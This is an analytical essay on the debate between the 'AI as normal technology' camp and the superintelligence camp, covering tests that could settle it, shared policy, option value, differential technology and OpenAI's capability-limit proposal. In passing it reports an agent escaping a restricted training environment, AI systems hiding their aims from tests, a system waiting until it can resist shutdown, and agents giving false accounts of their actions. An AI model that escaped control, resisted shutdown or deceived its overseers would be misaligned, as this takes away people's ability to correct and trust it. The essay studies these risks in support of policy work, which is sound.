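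The AI Futures Project's changing dates also make its forecast somewhat harder to disprove. In late 2025, three of its members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, two to four years later than their estimates that April. Changing an estimate after new evidence is good practice, but if the dates kept moving later at that rate, the forecast would never be proved wrong. Thompson reports a firmer forecast from Anthropic's Jack Clark, who put the chance of self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

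### Observations that would separate the views

The two camps said in November 2025 that they were developing measures to show which future is approaching. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, but the results would not settle much of the disagreement unless both sides accepted the thresholds in advance.

| What to measure | Against the normal technology view | Against the superintelligence view |
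|---|---|---|
| AI progress after AI takes over nearly all research at a leading company | The Epoch index rises by at least 28 points a year for two years | It rises by 14 points a year or less for two years |
| Papers by AI working without human help, which reviewers judge without knowing the author | Reviewers accept them as often as human papers by the end of 2028 | They accept them less than half as often at the end of 2032 |
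| Forecasts of political and economic events | AI's average error is at least 20% below that of the best human teams over 500 questions | AI is still behind those teams at the end of 2030 |
| US productivity growth | Above 5% a year for three years in a row | Below 3% a year for five years after strong AGI arrives |
| Ability to stop an AI system | A developer and a government try to stop one and fail for 30 days | No clear threshold |

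The first row comes closest to testing Good's argument. If progress doubled from its earlier rate, that would suggest that AI was speeding up its own development, especially if spending on computing had not also jumped. If AI did nearly all the research but the rate stayed at 14 points a year, some other bottleneck must be limiting progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Epoch would have to keep adding harder tests for the index to show either result.

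The forecasting test may produce an answer first. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, and a 20% smaller error is a fair interpretation of "meaningfully". The comparison has to be with people who have ordinary software but no advanced AI, because the prediction could never fail if they could use advanced AI themselves.

Productivity grew by about 3% a year during the internet boom that began in the mid-1990s, so three years of growth above 5% would be hard to call normal. This test would probably come too late to help anyone prepare, because AI would already have transformed much of the economy by then.

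The last row concerns agency and comes nearest to irreversibility. In the break-ins of 2026, the agents still depended on their developers' computers. If a system kept running for a month while its developer and a government tried to stop it, it would have done something no earlier technology had done on its own initiative. Years without such a case would be only weak evidence that people were still in control, because a system that intended to resist shutdown would have good reason to wait until it could succeed.

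## Do the two views call for different actions?

Most of these tests will take years, and governments and companies have to act in the meantime. To a surprising extent, the two views recommend the same measures. In July 2025 people from both camps spent two days at a workshop at CSET, a research centre in Washington, looking for firm disagreements about the next few years, and found none. Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. They worked from a first draft by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

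### What both camps agreed

Five of the statement's eleven points are forecasts. Besides making predictions about strong AGI and test scores, the signatories agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet but may still fail at everyday tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They were thinking of rare but spectacular failures, such as a system that goes off task, books nothing and then gives a false account of what it did.

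The other six points are about policy:

6. Nobody has solved alignment. Research on it should continue, but people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe.
7. AI systems should not run nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on their own. The AI Futures Project might allow some of this later, for systems that people have rigorously shown to be safe.
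8. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need legal protection.
9. Governments need staff who understand AI well enough to track it and test models.
10. Spreading useful AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn its weaknesses by using it.
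11. Governments should watch for a company that secretly uses AI to improve AI very quickly. Both camps think the secrecy would be dangerous, although they disagree about how far such improvement could go.

The list includes measures that companies have reason to oppose. A company that followed point 11 would have to tell the public about its latest capabilities and safety incidents, which would give competitors useful information. Agreement among researchers also hasn't produced much law. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that even transparency and auditing had led to no concrete federal action.

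### Resilience or restriction

The two camps disagree about who should have access to powerful AI. In the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide measures for resilience into four groups. Three are "no regret" policies, which should help whatever happens: protecting institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government, and setting up defences such as early warning systems. The fourth would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It includes encouraging competition, releasing models that anyone can download, and having several regulators instead of one. They cautiously recommend these policies too, provided governments are ready to change course. Changing course would be hard with downloadable models, because nobody can recall them after release.

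"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning downloadable models. If a few companies supplied everyone's AI, a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those few companies' staff could study the most advanced models closely enough to make them safer. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if somebody stole a model's files.

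Restriction can even give AI systems more power. Suppose a company doesn't trust its users to decide what is safe, so it leaves the decision to its chatbot. The chatbot could judge a suspicious request better if it could read the user's search history, so the company has a reason to give it more data and more decisions. People who fear an AI takeover should dislike this at least as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

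Kapoor and Narayanan add in a later essay that restriction would keep an AI capability scarce for a few months at most. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, with great effort, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and downloadable models are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce for longer would have to approve each release, and might end up controlling what researchers could publish. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

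A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also describe how programs that search software for security flaws became mainly defensive tools, even though attackers could freely get them, because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The same could happen with AI if hospitals and power companies get help finding and fixing flaws in their software before attackers have the same models.

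Preferring resilience doesn't require believing that AI is normal. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner takes seriously both very rapid progress and the danger that people will use AI to kill on an enormous scale. She still thinks strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and damage freedom.

The AI Futures Project's argument is about misaligned systems rather than people who misuse AI. Better defences don't help if the defenders' own AI systems are misaligned, though they might help if only some systems are misaligned. Resilience also depends on learning from mistakes, and the project thinks people may get "exactly one chance" with the greatest danger.

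The project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor have the wrong restrictions in mind. It would regulate large companies, which it expects to reach dangerous capabilities first, or have the United States and China agree to slow down. Either policy could help smaller developers catch up. The project doesn't want to ban downloadable models while leaving large companies alone. It also doubts that wide access makes governments better at responding to shocks. After a terrorist attack, for instance, officials could tighten financial sanctions more easily in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

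The banking example shows that a concentrated industry is easier to control, but Narayanan and Kapoor could point to 2008, when a few large banks nearly brought down the whole system. They also define resilience to include making harm less likely after a shock, as well as recovering from it. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA would obstruct a rogue AI system as well as a terrorist. Still, a sufficiently capable system could look for the one supplier that didn't screen, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Resilience can delay such a system or block some of its routes, but it can't be the last defence against it.

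| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, disclosure and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| DNA screening and better security for hospitals and power grids | Helps | Helps, but probably wouldn't stop a superintelligence |
| Liability for accidents that people survive | Helps | Helps, but can't deter the worst harms |
| Letting anyone download the most powerful models | Helps competition and defence | Does harm, because nobody can take them back |
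| Licences for only a few developers | Do harm, because they concentrate power | Help governments watch the developers |
| An international agreement to slow down | Delays the benefits | Gives safety researchers more time |

Even measures that help under both views compete for money and attention. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on how people use and misuse AI. The AI Futures Project answers that papers on problems such as bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences.

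One way to handle the conflicting rows is to treat AI as normal up to some level of capability and apply stricter rules above it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* took roughly this approach in November 2025. It called for AI at about the capability of that time to be used everywhere with minimal extra regulation, and it discussed superintelligence separately. This approach works only if people can tell when a system is about to pass the chosen level and are willing to wait before letting it do so.

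### What a year's delay is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. People can build later, but they can't easily restore the wilderness once they have built on it. If they expect to learn more about what the land is worth, it makes sense to give up some profit now to keep the choice open, even if they aren't especially averse to risk.

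Suppose launching an AI system has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 500. Waiting a year would reduce the gain to 90, because people would go without the benefits in the meantime.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 | 31 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and launch only if the system is safe | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |

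The delay itself subtracts 9, while learning the truth adds 50. Waiting can be better even if the year doesn't reveal everything. If the tests never reject a safe system and catch a fraction *d* of the dangerous ones, waiting is worth 31 + 50*d*, which is better than launching now when the tests catch more than 18% of dangerous systems.

Now suppose that any trouble would show soon after launch, and the company could withdraw the system before the damage exceeded 50. Launching immediately would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. That is better than waiting, even if the year's delay would establish for certain whether the system was harmful, because launching would also show this while keeping the damage limited.

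Narayanan and Kapoor's position resembles this last case. They expect to correct most mistakes and think people learn about a technology largely by using it. The AI Futures Project thinks the worst mistake would be irreversible and wants to give researchers time to solve alignment first. Both can accept the same arithmetic and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what people would learn from a delay and how much of the damage they could undo.

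The AI Futures Project's case for delay is weaker if dangerous systems hide their aims. Tests may then catch fewer than 18% of them, in which case a year of testing would be worse than launching immediately. The project would answer that the year should go into better tests and training methods. It could also say that the possible loss is far more than 500. If the loss were above 900, launching without new information would be worse than not launching at all, so people should wait until they learned something, however long that took.

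A developer will usually value the information too little. Suppose the developer collects the whole gain but bears only 100 of the possible loss of 500, with the rest falling on outsiders. Launching now is then worth 80 to the developer and waiting is worth 71 + 10*d*, so it will wait only for tests that catch more than 90% of dangerous systems. The externality therefore leads it both to take too much risk and to skip tests that society would want. Competition makes this worse, because if a rival launches the same system during the year, the cautious company loses its sales and the public faces the danger anyway.

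### Changing the order of inventions

People who can't stop a dangerous technology may still be able to develop protection against it first. Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in 2002. He thought someone would always evade a ban on a profitable technology, and that for some inventions, such as tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single violation could be fatal. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

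Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 into a principle for governments and research funders. They would use the interactions between technologies to reduce risk by changing which arrive first. A protective technology might make a risky one safer, limit the damage it does, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal. A vaccine that is ready before a dangerous virus escapes is worth far more than the same vaccine a year later. Much of the vaccine's value also goes to people who never paid for its development, so an economist would expect companies to invest too little in it and would consider a subsidy to increase what Nielsen calls the supply of safety.

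Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. The spread of a technology can also depend on a single supplier. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. People in the industry told Nielsen that rivals would find its lead surprisingly hard to close, and he thinks it might take them well over a decade. This weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with nuclear weapons, because chips are a physical bottleneck of a kind. But controlling the supply of chips does more to limit who can train a frontier model than who can run one already released.

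Nielsen worries mainly that well-informed people often can't agree on which technologies are protective. A shield against nuclear missiles might make a country feel safer and so more willing to attack, and its enemies might attack before the shield was finished. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI or let companies influence their thoughts. Bostrom classed some methods of cooling the planet as dangerous, while other people count on them to limit climate change. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it from everyone else.

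Bostrom's original paper, for example, listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help protect people from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective. Yet he has come to think it plausible, and unsettling, that people may need superintelligence to develop protective technologies in time.

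The objection is strongest for technologies whose uses are still far off. Nielsen agrees that fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, and DNA screening probably belongs with them. Alignment research is harder to classify. It is meant to make AI safer, but if Nielsen is right that it also makes AI products more profitable, it may speed up the development of more dangerous systems. He suggests that independent people with different outlooks should regularly reassess whether such work is protective. That seems right, though it would be awkward for a funder to tell a successful laboratory that its research now increases risk.

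Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands mainly for defensive and the "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics and secure software. He especially likes defences that don't give anyone control over the people they protect. An air filter works without a government knowing who is ill, but a government can use a surveillance system that catches terrorists to catch dissidents too. His test is therefore narrower than the one that led Bostrom in 2002 to count surveillance as a technology that reduces risk.

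Buterin makes an exception for superintelligent AI. He thinks people should be uniquely careful with it, because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth and could drive them extinct. In early 2025 he proposed starting with liability rules. If those weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. For example, large AI chips might stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week.

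This approach combines the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend with an emergency pause they would probably dislike. It avoids some of their objections, since a pause that affects everyone doesn't favour a few companies. But whoever controlled the approvals would have enormous power over the world economy, and the pause would be worthwhile only if people used the time well.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

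On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but that people must keep control of their own future. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

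The proposal addresses the externality that puts a company at a disadvantage if it pauses alone. OpenAI reports that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described the pause as having "a real competitive cost". If every leading company had to stop at the same point, none would lose its place by stopping.

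OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of capability and quotes a commenter who prefers it to measuring computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

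Companies might also reach a limit much sooner than they expected when they set it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. A limit set 0.1 below the current score would be about four and a half years away at the old rate, but less than eight months away at the new one.

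Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, mainly to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after it has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve science problems, write code and follow instructions, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss whatever the model gains in that later stage.

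Pigou's tax has the same problem whenever officials tax something easy to measure instead of the harm itself. When Britain taxed houses by their number of windows, some owners bricked up windows and paid less tax, though they were just as rich. An AI company near the limit could likewise stop improving its model's text prediction and make the model more dangerous in other ways. OpenAI also measured its models on its own private code, so another company's score would be comparable only if both used the same text. The companies could hardly publish that text, because models might then train on it. An independent tester could keep the text secret and run the measurements, along with tests of what finished models can do.

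In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, because Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. A limit that can move can still be meaningful. A town may reasonably raise a speed limit after it improves a road, but drivers know the current limit and the police can fine them for breaking it.

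Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The example of the delayed launch suggests that this would be more useful to someone who expects superintelligence than a pause of fixed length, because the company would go ahead only after people had learned something relevant. But a developer that bears a fifth of the possible loss has a reason to accept weak evidence that its monitoring works, so somebody else should judge the evidence.

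Narayanan and Kapoor's principles make a limit on AI capability harder to justify in some ways and easier in others. In their May 2026 essay, they called a government intervention more extraordinary if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic decisions. A capability limit would be precautionary. But if the danger is that a company's own agents escape, the limit restricts the party responsible, which makes it easier to justify than limiting a company because criminals might misuse its product. A voluntary agreement doesn't use emergency powers, but nobody has voted for it. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which would require a role for legislatures that the proposal has yet to describe.

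Both camps should welcome the published figures, whatever they think of the limits. The joint statement called for information about capability trends to flow quickly out of the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing its scores and complained that Anthropic hadn't shared as much. Anthropic published its own scores within days.
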